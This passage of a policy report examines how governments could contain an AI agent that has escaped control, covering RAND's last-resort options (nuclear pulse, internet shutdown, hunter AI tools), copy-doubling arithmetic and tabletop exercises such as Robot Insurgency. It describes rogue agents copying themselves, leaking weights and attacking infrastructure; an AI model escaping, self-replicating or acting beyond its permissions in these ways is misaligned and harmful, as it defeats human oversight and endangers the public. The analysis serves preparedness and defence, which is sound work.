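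Even a thorough search can't prove that no copy remains. Under Gruetzemacher's idea of containment, the system may survive as long as it can't operate freely. That is a more realistic aim than finding every file, since a stored copy does nothing until something runs it. But somebody has to keep watching, possibly for years, and no American, British or European plan clearly assigns that job.

### Harm that nobody can undo

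An agent can do permanent harm in ten minutes. If it publishes the psychiatric records of a hospital's patients, the hospital can disconnect the agent and the developer can delete every copy of the model, but neither can make the records private again. Deaths are the clearest example of permanent harm, and destroyed data may also be unrecoverable if the victim had no separate backup.

Shutting a system down still prevents further harm, but it cannot undo harm already done. For incidents like these, the speed of the early steps matters more than how drastic the later ones are. A government that needs two days to obtain a court order may be able to stop a slow theft of money but act too late to protect the hospital's records.

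Most definitions of loss of control concern whether people can regain control of the system. Stix and colleagues found that the EU's Code of Practice doesn't necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes "no clear path to regaining control". By either definition, the people running the hospital have regained control once the agent stops, even though patients may still be affected.

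Stix and colleagues come closer to the distinction by scoring a scenario's severity separately from its persistence. But they use economic damage as a proxy for both, which is a weak guide to what can be undone. A factory may lose a billion dollars and rebuild within a year, while the leaked records might cost relatively little and stay public forever.

### Systems that people depend on

Even if authorities can find the system and switch it off, doing so could cause about as much harm as leaving it running. For example, a regional ambulance service might use one AI system to direct its vehicles after closing its human dispatch centre. If the system started to behave dangerously, an official would have to weigh the immediate harm it might do against the harm of having no dispatcher.

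Gruetzemacher counts this kind of dependence as a possible loss of control even if no AI system resists anyone. People might rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or they might be unable to agree to switch it off. He also expects the most drastic containment measures to be extremely harmful themselves. Losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and losing electricity could directly affect life-support equipment.

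Dependence is the easiest of these problems to reduce beforehand. An ambulance service can keep enough human dispatchers to work for a week without AI, whereas nobody can recall published weights or reverse a death. It can also use two systems from different developers, which protects it unless both have the same fault. However, the service must pay every year for staff and equipment that seem unnecessary until an emergency, so managers are likely to cut them first.

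A sensible order therefore depends on whether people rely on the system. If nobody does, officials can shut it down first and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm would do little harm. For the ambulance system, they may do better to remove its riskiest permissions, put a person in charge of each decision and switch it off in stages. Whoever writes the order has to know in advance whether people depend on the system. A health authority is probably the agency that knows this about the ambulance system, but none of the AI-specific procedures clearly involves one.

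### RAND's last resorts

Once copies of a model have spread around the world and threaten human survival, all of these steps may be inadequate. In his RAND study, Vermeer examined the conditions under which each of his three last resorts would work.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The field could peak at 50,000 volts per metre, which would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor, enough to ruin small components. But a metal-clad building without windows would reduce the field about tenfold, and data centres may well have comparable protection. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between detonations.

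Nobody can find out whether this attack would work without carrying it out. It would cripple power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and it would look like a first strike to other nuclear states. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. He suggests that if officials can identify specific targets, they would do better to cut power to a data centre or a region. That is the sixth step in the Brown study, which American officials can't lawfully take quickly.

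A worldwide internet shutdown might stop an AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examined three ways to attempt one:

- Officials could disrupt the routing system that directs traffic between networks. They would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of these are probably outside the United States.
- They could shut down the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and the directory mainly serves human convenience, so a capable AI might hardly miss it.
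- They could physically disconnect cables and exchange points. There are more than 1,500 active exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other paths.

Each would seriously damage finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

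The third option is to use specialised AI tools against the model. Some would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the hostile system needs, and others would find and delete its copies. This would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work. But the tools are speculative and might get out of control, and restrictions strict enough to prevent that might leave them too weak to stop the hostile system. Defenders could, however, give them entire data centres, while the hostile system would have to break into computers to get its processing power.

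Vermeer also considers combining the options, using tools to remove the AI, an internet shutdown to limit its spread and the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Even this combination might fail. He concludes that governments should plan with their allies before a crisis and that prevention matters most. He recommends planning with allies partly because his study looked only at what one country could do alone, and planning ahead would make local and national responses available in many countries at once.

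### Whether a partial shutdown is worth ordering

Shutting down a model in one country does not stop copies running in others. The British government made a version of this argument against blocking models in the UK. It applies especially to open-weight models, which thousands of people abroad may be running.

An AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and Gruetzemacher thinks it would also need robots and factories to function at global scale. His account of containment suggests that authorities could limit what the system can do by taking away enough of these, without removing them all, while they look for the remaining copies. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, an online forum post, argues that present-day AI systems may become dangerous while they still have weaknesses people can exploit, such as a need for large amounts of computing power.

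How long a partial shutdown sets an AI back depends on whether it can replace the copies it has lost. If authorities stop 70% of the running copies and the remaining 30% can double their number every week, the total will recover in about 12 days. If suitable hardware is scarce and its owners are watching it, the copies can't double, and the reduction may last. The argument for partial containment is therefore stronger for large models that need specialised machines than for small ones that run almost anywhere.

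Time also helps more in some incidents than in others. Twelve days would be enough to warn the organisations in the Brown example, replace their passwords and fix the flaws that let the agent in. Officials could also ask other governments to stop the copies on their territory. Twelve days would not help patients whose records were already public. The ambulance service might benefit if it could bring back enough retired dispatchers in that time.

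A broad shutdown could also harm the defenders, who may depend on AI as much as Hugging Face did in July. A government that shut down every large data centre might lose the tools it needed to find the remaining copies of the model. If it could identify the affected customers, it would do better to disconnect only them.

The forum post also says that buying time might be useless if AI capabilities jump quickly to far beyond human level. The first system to escape and seriously threaten humanity would then very likely be the last, because nobody could resist it effectively. The post calls this theory compelling but cites some recent evidence against such a jump: agents have become more capable and general while still lagging behind people at long-term planning. A government can't settle in advance whether the jump will happen, but it can prepare for the agent in the rented data centre, where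 a shutdown in one country would stop the whole system if officials could get the order out in time.

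## What governments have rehearsed, and why so little of it is irreversible

Officials could send a shutdown order faster if they had practised it. American and European officials have taken part in a fair number of AI exercises since 2024, but have mostly practised responding to human attackers. Think tanks wrote the best-known scenarios in which an AI model acts by itself.

### Exercises about human attackers

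On 13 June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia and agencies including the FBI and the NSA met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They talked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and how they would share information about it. In CISA's announcement, an executive from the security firm Palo Alto Networks described the scenario as "the compromise of a critical AI system", so the AI was the target of the attack rather than its source.

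CISA used the lessons to draft its AI playbook, then tested the draft in a second tabletop exercise. This time the participants included critical infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This is the clearest public example of a government using exercises to improve an AI procedure before publishing it. CISA could do the same for control incidents, and the discussion could fit into an afternoon.

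The US Army's exercise on 27 April 2026 was closer to market research, because the Army wanted to find existing AI tools that could help defend its networks. Fourteen senior cybersecurity executives spent half a day at the Pentagon working through a fictional Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The Army's cyber commander identified 19 points for improvement, and the Army hoped to begin trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Faster defences would also help against an AI agent that attacked without being told to, but the participants didn't practise stopping one.

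The EU's cyber exercise that June was far larger. Some 5,000 experts spent two days responding to a simulated attack on rail and maritime networks, in the first EU-wide test of the 2025 cyber blueprint (European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026)). If copies of a model turned up in the Netherlands and Poland, the cyber authorities would need many of the same contacts. But organisers have little reason to involve the AI Office in a simulated railway attack, so the exercise probably didn't test the weakest connection in such a case, between the AI Office and the national authorities.

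A smaller set of European exercises came closer to an irreversible incident. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, developed a tabletop exercise and ran it once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each time, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had some leverage over that developer, but lost it in the second half, when a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

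*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. It also reports that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Both problems would arise in a control incident, although in this scenario the police could still look for the criminals.

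The UK's next big exercise, Operation Albiston Shadow, is also about human enemies. It is planned for 2027 and will involve ministers and hundreds of officials over several days. It will test the response to "hybrid" attacks on Britain, meaning hostile acts short of open war, and will complement a NATO exercise. Defence Online reports that the government is also revising its War Books, the classified crisis plans last updated in 2004.

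The government announced the exercise to Parliament on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. In the same statement, the minister Darren Jones warned of AI "weaponised by criminals against us", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades*. The organisers still have time to add an AI agent that nobody controls, which might fit naturally because officials facing a hybrid attack often don't know who is behind it.

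Others have held exercises on related subjects. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day-long session on possible AI futures, which produced recommendations for further planning (CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*). The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP convenes tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency response* describes a discussion among American public safety and federal agencies about the dangers current AI tools pose to emergency services.

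### Exercises about an AI acting by itself

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-plays about AI systems that fail without an attacker. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes after someone has used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents publicly reported up to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. These incidents included discrimination and user error, and few would have needed an emergency response, so the figure is weak evidence that official exercises focus too much on attackers.

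Brennen's most useful advice for a control incident is that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before deployment. People may need weeks to understand why a system failed, and somebody has to decide what to do with it in the meantime.

The Institute for Security and Technology rehearsed a possible loss of control over AI on 8 April 2025, at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played foreign governments and American agencies such as the CIA. They received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at a frontier AI company, then signs of foreign interference, and then hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

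One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes his remark and says that the exercise would inform further research on loss of control. One of the exercise's two hosts later co-wrote the institute's scale of warning signs, published in February 2026.

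The exercise that most closely matches an irreversible control incident is RAND's *Robot Insurgency*, which is about rogue AI agents. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Eleven of the officials took part in the fourth run. The serving officials came from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies.

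The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. By then the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

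The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. A government could hardly do both, so participants asked for faster ways to trace an attack and a back channel to Beijing. They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

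In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. In one run, participants realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. Participants indicated that the United States had not done the planning or built the capabilities needed to find, track and shut down compromised systems.

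These are useful findings for a two-hour discussion, but the scenario skips the most hopeful stage of an incident, when the agent is still in a single rented data centre and a quick order might stop it. By the time participants learn that AI agents are responsible, the agents are already everywhere. A version that started a week earlier would test more of what a government could realistically do.

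RAND has used the same format for other AI crises. In *Viral Uplift*, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten times with 119 participants, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic. The harm is irreversible, but the AI is only a tool.

The only new rehearsals made public since the break-outs of summer 2026 seem to be the companies' own. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are running scenarios of a runaway AI. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies expect a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Lawson is sceptical, and argues that for thirty years cyber policy experts have repeatedly described an inevitable disaster and journalists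 have treated the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

### The exercises side by side

The table covers the main exercises that officials have held, joined or announced.

| Exercise | Type | What the AI did | Did officials use their real powers? | Could anyone switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 and a later second exercise | Tabletop | It was the target of an attack | No, but they discussed their own procedures | Not reported |
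| US Army, April 2026 | Tabletop | An adversary used it as a weapon | No | Not by the Army |
| Cyber Europe, June 2026 | Large cyber exercise | No known part | Not reported | Does not apply |
| RAND Europe and partners, published July 2026 | Tabletop | Criminals used it as a weapon | No, they played cabinet members | Perhaps through the developer at first, but not once the open-weight model appeared |
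| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Tabletop | It may have escaped control | No, participants played roles | Unclear |
| RAND's *Robot Insurgency*, spring 2025 | Tabletop | It acted uninstructed | No, participants played roles | No |
| RAND's *Viral Uplift*, published April 2026 | Tabletop | People misused it to create a virus | No | It would not have stopped the virus |
| Albiston Shadow, 2027 | Multi-day national exercise | Not announced | Ministers will take part | Not announced |

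In *Robot Insurgency*, the AI acted without instructions and nobody could switch it off. But RAND organised the exercise rather than a government, and even the serving officials who took part were only advising a fictional president.

### Whether anyone has rehearsed the irreversible case

Officials have at least talked through incidents in which copies of a model were out of reach and incidents in which the harm was permanent. Those in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to deal with published weights that no developer could recall. Participants in *Viral Uplift* faced a pandemic. *Robot Insurgency* included deaths and agents spread around the world, and its participants worried about how shutting down infrastructure would affect the people who relied on it.

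Some officials have therefore considered an irreversible incident, but no American, British or EU authority is publicly known to have run its own exercise in which an AI acting without instructions has spread too far to be recalled and officials have to use their real procedures. The public record also includes no functional exercise on any control incident, even an easily reversible one.

Governments may have rehearsed more than they have disclosed. CISA didn't reveal its scenario to the press in June 2024, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice for a tabletop exercise, but the agency later published it on its website. The British government hasn't said which threats Albiston Shadow will simulate (Manx Radio's *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year*). An exercise about losing control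 of an AI could easily be classified, particularly if it revealed how to disable a data centre, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that none has taken place.

Officials' statements are somewhat better evidence. In 2025, participants including serving defence and intelligence officials told RAND that the United States hadn't thought through a response. In October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that Britain was still developing its plans for a specialist team. Secrecy rules might have kept these officials from mentioning a classified exercise. But Britain can't have tested a team that doesn't exist yet, and if the United States had a secret plan, some of the people who might have to carry it out apparently didn't know about it.

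### Why there have been so few

The record mostly fits the explanation that organisations rehearse their own jobs. CISA practised sharing information about cyber incidents, the Army looked for ways to defend its own networks, and the EU's cybersecurity agency organised a cyberattack exercise. No American agency clearly has the job of stopping an uncontrolled AI agent, and in Britain responsibility for AI seems to have moved during 2026.

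British ministers defend the system of lead departments on grounds that make this gap more likely. Angela Eagle, the security minister, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that the people who know a sector best should think about its emergencies, and that a national emergency agency would have to prepare for everything without specialist knowledge (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). This is sensible for floods or bank failures, where a department already knows the sector, but a new kind of emergency first has to be assigned to someone. An official told the same hearing that since Covid the Cabinet Office has shared responsibility for the largest crises with lead departments, so it could organise an AI exercise without waiting for a department to volunteer.

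Britain's way of listing risks adds to the problem. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says that the national risk assessment covers events that could happen within two to five years. Each has a lead department and a worst-case scenario for planners. The government lists AI separately as a chronic risk, so it has no ready-made scenario for an exercise.

The register the government published in July 2026 has a new category, "digital resilience failure", that might help. It draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world. An escaped agent that disabled hospital systems would resemble that outage in one respect, because nobody would have intended the damage. Planners could adapt the category without first deciding whether loss of control deserves its own entry.

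China's experience suggests that listing AI as an emergency doesn't by itself lead a government to rehearse for it. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Guidelines for generative AI services, issued that September, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The three Western governments seem to lack both a place for AI in their general emergency plans and an agreed way to rank incidents, which China has at least on paper.

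Even so, there's no public sign that China has rehearsed the AI part of its plan. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies and government agencies hold regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near-misses, but they don't name any that have taken place. The lack of a public record is again weak evidence, since the Chinese authorities might not announce an exercise.

In early 2026, Chinese regulators acted on a real case when they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned companies and government agencies because of concerns about data security. China's computer emergency team also warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Officials showed they could quickly limit the use of an agent, but they didn't have to find and stop one that was already out of control.

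The lack of an agreed escalation threshold is a weaker explanation. It hampers a response, as in the RAND Europe exercises, where officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of dealing with it. But it did not prevent those exercises, which revealed the problem. A government without a threshold has more reason to rehearse, and the organisers can decide when in the scenario officials are called in.

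Companies hold much of the expertise, as *Robot Insurgency*'s participants pointed out, but they haven't been hard to recruit. OpenAI took part in both CISA's first exercise and the Army's. A developer might be less willing to help write a scenario in which its own model escapes, because the details could embarrass the company or be used in a lawsuit, but RAND's researchers wrote theirs without a company's confidential records. The larger problem may be that companies and governments are practising separately. A company's staff can rehearse calling the government many times without learning whether anyone there knows how to respond.

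European governments might hesitate partly because the models run in American data centres, and a minister who can't switch those off may see little to practise. That doesn't explain the lack of such exercises in the United States, where the main Western developers are based. European governments could still rehearse the parts they do control, such as disconnecting hospitals and reaching the developer at night. The FlowGPT exercise avoided the problem by giving each country its own developer, which made the discussion livelier but less realistic for most of Europe.

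There's little evidence that fear of alarming the public has prevented exercises. Eagle told the Lords committee that "we do not want to frighten people", but she was talking about a publicity campaign on household preparedness. Her government had just announced that it would rehearse an attack on the country, which could itself alarm people. Organisers can also keep a scenario secret. The fear seems to matter more once a crisis has begun. In two of RAND's four runs, participants worried that panic would limit their options, and they couldn't agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots.

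Political embarrassment may explain this better than public alarm. In the RAND Europe scenario, ministers who acted against FlowGPT's developer had to admit that the government had failed to govern a company it had publicly backed. A government promoting its AI industry may not want to rehearse that admission, although no official seems to have given this as a reason.

Some of the delay has ordinary causes. The British government announced in July 2026 that it would hold Albiston Shadow the following year, so a national exercise prompted by the summer's break-outs would probably not have happened yet. In the United States, CISA had to cancel exercises during February's funding lapse. Neither reason applies to a two-hour tabletop exercise, which governments have had ample time to hold.

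Irreversible scenarios are also hard to rehearse because nobody knows how they should end. In an ordinary cyber exercise, the defenders remove the intruder and restore the systems, and evaluators can compare what they did with the plan. Participants in *Robot Insurgency* wanted to counterattack but didn't know how, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Organisers may reasonably worry that senior officials will spend a morning on such a scenario and learn nothing they can use.

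Governments do rehearse other disasters that have no clear end. Britain held its largest ever pandemic exercise in 2025. An exercise can stop at a decision, long before the crisis itself would end. RAND's researchers ended their exercise once participants had recommended a course of action to the president. In future runs, they may give participants a ready-made response plan to criticise, which would also suit a government with no plan of its own to test.

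## What a tested response would require

A government that borrowed a ready-made plan would still have to test whether its own staff could carry it out. Hansard's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026) records how an untested plan failed in Scotland during Storm Éowyn in January 2025, when thousands of homes lost power. The MP Graeme Downie said that one village had an almost ten-year-old plan to open its community centre in an emergency. The villagers knew about the plan, but the council had forgotten it and didn't know who had the keys. In a control incident, officials might find that they don't have a hosting company's night-time phone number, or that nobody has drafted the legal order they need.

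### Eight parts and their pass marks

A response to a control incident has at least eight parts. Before an exercise starts, evaluators should agree on what counts as passing each part, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The times below are suggestions for a fast-moving incident.

| Part | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Detection signal | Organisers plant a warning sign without telling the staff on duty, and a person recognises it within 30 minutes |
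| Severity scale | Two teams in separate rooms get the same facts and choose the same level within 15 minutes |
| Notification deadline | The developer reaches a government duty officer at night within an hour of discovering the incident |
| Decision-maker with legal authority | A named official or deputy takes charge and signs an order within two hours, and a lawyer confirms the power behind it |
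| Containment orders | The data centre's night staff check that the order is genuine, then disconnect the right machines and no others |
| Contact with other governments | A foreign official who can act confirms the message and says what will happen next |
| Public communication | Every agency gives the same accurate advice, including what people should do |
| Criteria for restarting | Officials refuse a restart that doesn't meet conditions they wrote down beforehand |

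The severity scale is probably the hardest part to write. Gomez and Machado offer a starting point with eight checks for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is excluded from the scheme, as military uses are. If there is no immediate trigger, such as stolen weights, they consider whether the incident is part of a larger pattern and rate the harm on a five-level scale.

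A less severe incident can still qualify if countries have to cooperate to contain it, or if irreversible harm spreads beyond the country where it began. A near-miss can justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that matters to other developers or countries. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing a measurable substitute in advance for any legal test that would take too long to apply. For instance, "serious disruption" could become "10,000 people without ambulance cover for an hour", which an official can check quickly.

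Notification needs a separate test from detection, because reporting deadlines, including the one that Ortega proposes, start only when the company discovers the incident.

The fourth part would expose gaps in the law as well as in training. An American team would probably fail it even with practice, because no official clearly has the power to give the order. British ministers would struggle to make emergency regulations in two hours.

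To contain a model, officials need to know beforehand what they can safely disconnect. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to draw a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking their own operations and what they would lose by doing nothing. He also recommends listing the access keys and accounts that belong to AI systems, which responders would otherwise have to track down during an incident. In his experience, the teams that respond well did this governance work before an incident.

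Potential victims need some of this preparation too. In a self-assessment, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether their plans cover a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call and what to ask for. Hospitals and utilities could answer the same questions before taking part in an exercise.

The restart criteria need particular care in an irreversible incident. If officials require every copy of the model to be gone, they may never be able to approve a restart. A more useful condition is that engineers have closed the route by which the model escaped, and that a restart wouldn't give the remaining copies anything they lack, such as working passwords.

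### What an hour of delay costs

The total delay before a response takes effect is the time spent detecting the incident, verifying it, notifying the authorities, deciding what to do and acting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a single escaped copy becomes two after 24 hours, four after 48 hours and so on. The number of copies is then

copies = 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

which gives 8 copies after 72 hours and 32,768 after 15 days. Nobody knows how fast a real model could spread, so it's worth seeing how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

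| Copies double every | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | After 5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 | 64 | 1,024 | About 1.1 billion |
| 24 hours | 2 | 8 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 3 days | About 1.3 | 2 | About 3 | 32 |
| 7 days | About 1.1 | About 1.3 | About 1.6 | About 4 |

The fractions are averages. There isn't nearly enough suitable hardware to run the billion copies in the top row, so growth would slow long before reaching that number. If copies doubled weekly, a government could take two weeks to respond and still face only a handful. Officials would face tens of thousands if copies doubled daily and a company used all of California's usual 15-day reporting period.

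Suppose the 72 hours consist of 36 for detection, 12 for verification, 6 for notification, 12 for the decision and 6 for action. If copies double daily, halving the detection time reduces the final number of copies from 8 to just under 5. Halving the time for verification or the decision leaves about 7, and halving the time for notification or action leaves slightly more.

Detection matters most only because it takes longest. An hour saved at any stage cuts the final number by the same proportion, about 3% if the number doubles daily, so the best place to start is the stage where an hour is easiest to save. The break-outs of 2026 suggest that this is usually detection, since companies went days or months without knowing what their agents had done.

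But governments don't control most of that monitoring. They can shorten the decision themselves by drafting orders and naming deputies in advance, which may take little effort. They can also ask companies to call as soon as they start verifying a serious alert, so that verification and notification overlap. In the example, this would save six hours.

The model may also keep spreading while responders act. If the copies double daily, a team that can shut down ten a day will gradually eliminate eight copies, which produce new ones at a rate of between five and six a day. The same team will fall further behind if it starts a day later, when there are sixteen copies producing about eleven a day. An exercise should therefore measure how many copies responders can stop in a day as well as how quickly they stop the first.

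The formula covers only harm that grows with the number of copies, so it doesn't apply to a single agent that leaks a hospital's records.

### A one-day exercise without full recovery

A functional exercise could test most of this in a working day, though the preparation would take longer. The United States built up to its 2019 pandemic exercise over seven months. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) list a federal tabletop exercise in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and the functional exercise in August. A government with no AI plan would need at least one tabletop exercise first, partly so that evaluators have a plan to compare people's actions against.

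The exercise's organisers could rent servers from several hosting companies and install harmless programs that stand in for copies of a model. Only the organisers would know how many programs they had installed. Officials would use their real phones, lawyers and drafting procedures, and the hosting companies would agree beforehand to treat an order marked "exercise" as binding. An ambulance service would take part using simulated calls, so that no real patient had to wait.

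| Time | What participants learn | Decisions it forces | What evaluators measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, opening report | A developer's engineer phones the duty officer. The weights of an unreleased model have left the company, and a copy is running at a named hosting company. Nobody has found any harm yet. | Who leads? How severe is it? Should the host disconnect the copy now or save evidence first? | Minutes until one person takes charge, and until the host disconnects the right server |
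| 10:30, first development | The agent has posted the weights on a public site, and thousands of people have downloaded them. More copies are running, including one abroad. | Should officials stop trying to recall every copy? Whom do they call abroad, and whom do they warn first? | Minutes until a foreign official agrees to act; share of threatened organisations warned within an hour |
| 13:00, second development | An agent using one of the copies is inside a data centre that also runs a region's ambulance dispatch. | Should the operator isolate some machines or close the building? When do human dispatchers take over? | Minutes without dispatch; simulated calls answered late; other customers cut off |
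| 15:30, third development | A false report that hospitals are closing spreads online. The developer asks to restart its main service, which some hospitals use. | What should the public hear, and from whom? Has the developer met the conditions for restarting? | Minutes until an accurate statement; contradictions between agencies; whether anyone checked the written conditions |

After the development at 10:30, full recovery is no longer possible, so the aim becomes limiting harm and keeping services running. Evaluators should watch how long participants take to accept this change, because officials who spend the afternoon trying to track down every download may neglect ambulance services.

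At 17:00 the day team hands over to a night team, and the organisers question the newcomers. The night team should be able to say which copies are unaccounted for, who is watching for them and what would justify waking a minister. The organisers then reveal how many dummy copies there were. They might pass a team that stopped 9 of 12 and kept the ambulances running, but fail one that stopped all 12 by closing the data centre for four hours with no dispatchers ready.

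Passive dummy programs can't show how a capable model would resist. Organisers could make the exercise somewhat more realistic by starting a new dummy copy on another server every few hours, which would put the team in the race described above. To make a repeat exercise harder, they could stage two or more serious incidents in the same week. The SANS checklist includes a question about whether companies have rehearsed this.

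### What Cygnus and Crimson Contagion changed

Britain and the United States both held large pandemic exercises in the few years before Covid-19, so we can compare what officials rehearsed with what happened. A pandemic is also a reasonable stand-in for an AI model that has spread too far to recall, because a virus can't be recalled either.

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). It simulated four COBR meetings in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Evaluators concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons.

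The government was much worse at acting on the lessons. Ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February, but the Inquiry found no reference to that central conclusion. They asked for a new board to fix the problems, but it didn't meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Many of the staff had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit, though the Inquiry thought the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

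The exercise led officials to draft a pandemic bill and do some work on managing excess deaths by January 2020. The Brexit planning may also have helped a little, since ministers told the Inquiry that it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place on 13–16 August 2019 and simulated a new strain of bird flu spreading between people. *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that participants were confused about which agency led various parts of the response and that states had trouble requesting supplies from the federal government. *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report*, by the US health department (HHS), is dated January 2020. Health officials told GAO that the COVID-19 pandemic arrived before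 they could act on the exercise's findings.

Many of the same difficulties then appeared in the response to Covid-19. Crimson Contagion was an impressive forecast, but it had little chance to improve anything. Five months is a normal time to spend writing a report on a large exercise. Leading AI developers may release new models in that time, so officials should fix simple faults, such as a wrong phone number, the week they find them.

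GAO counted 74 American exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019. It could get details of only 42. For some of the others, agencies had never written a report or couldn't find one. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, GAO identified 155 problems that involved more than one agency. About two-thirds concerned coordination or information, and such problems recurred throughout the decade.

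The exercises may still have helped, despite this record. Homeland Security officials told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and agencies had revised their plans in that time. Nobody can observe how the response would have gone without that work.

The US response to COVID-19 allows a rough comparison between rehearsed and unrehearsed procedures. The US health department had never rehearsed bringing Americans home during a pandemic, and when the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, nobody was sure which agency was in charge. This seems to favour rehearsal, but requests for supplies also went badly in 2020, even though officials had rehearsed those only months earlier.

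A comparison with South Korea suggests that fixing the weaknesses an exercise reveals matters more than holding the exercise. After an outbreak of the disease MERS in 2015, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it was able to detect Covid-19 cases in January 2020. Britain held an exercise on MERS, called Alice, in February 2016. One of the resulting tasks was to write a briefing on South Korea's experience, but the health department never assigned the tasks to anyone, and the briefing remained unfinished. South Korea learned from a real outbreak and differed from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exercises.

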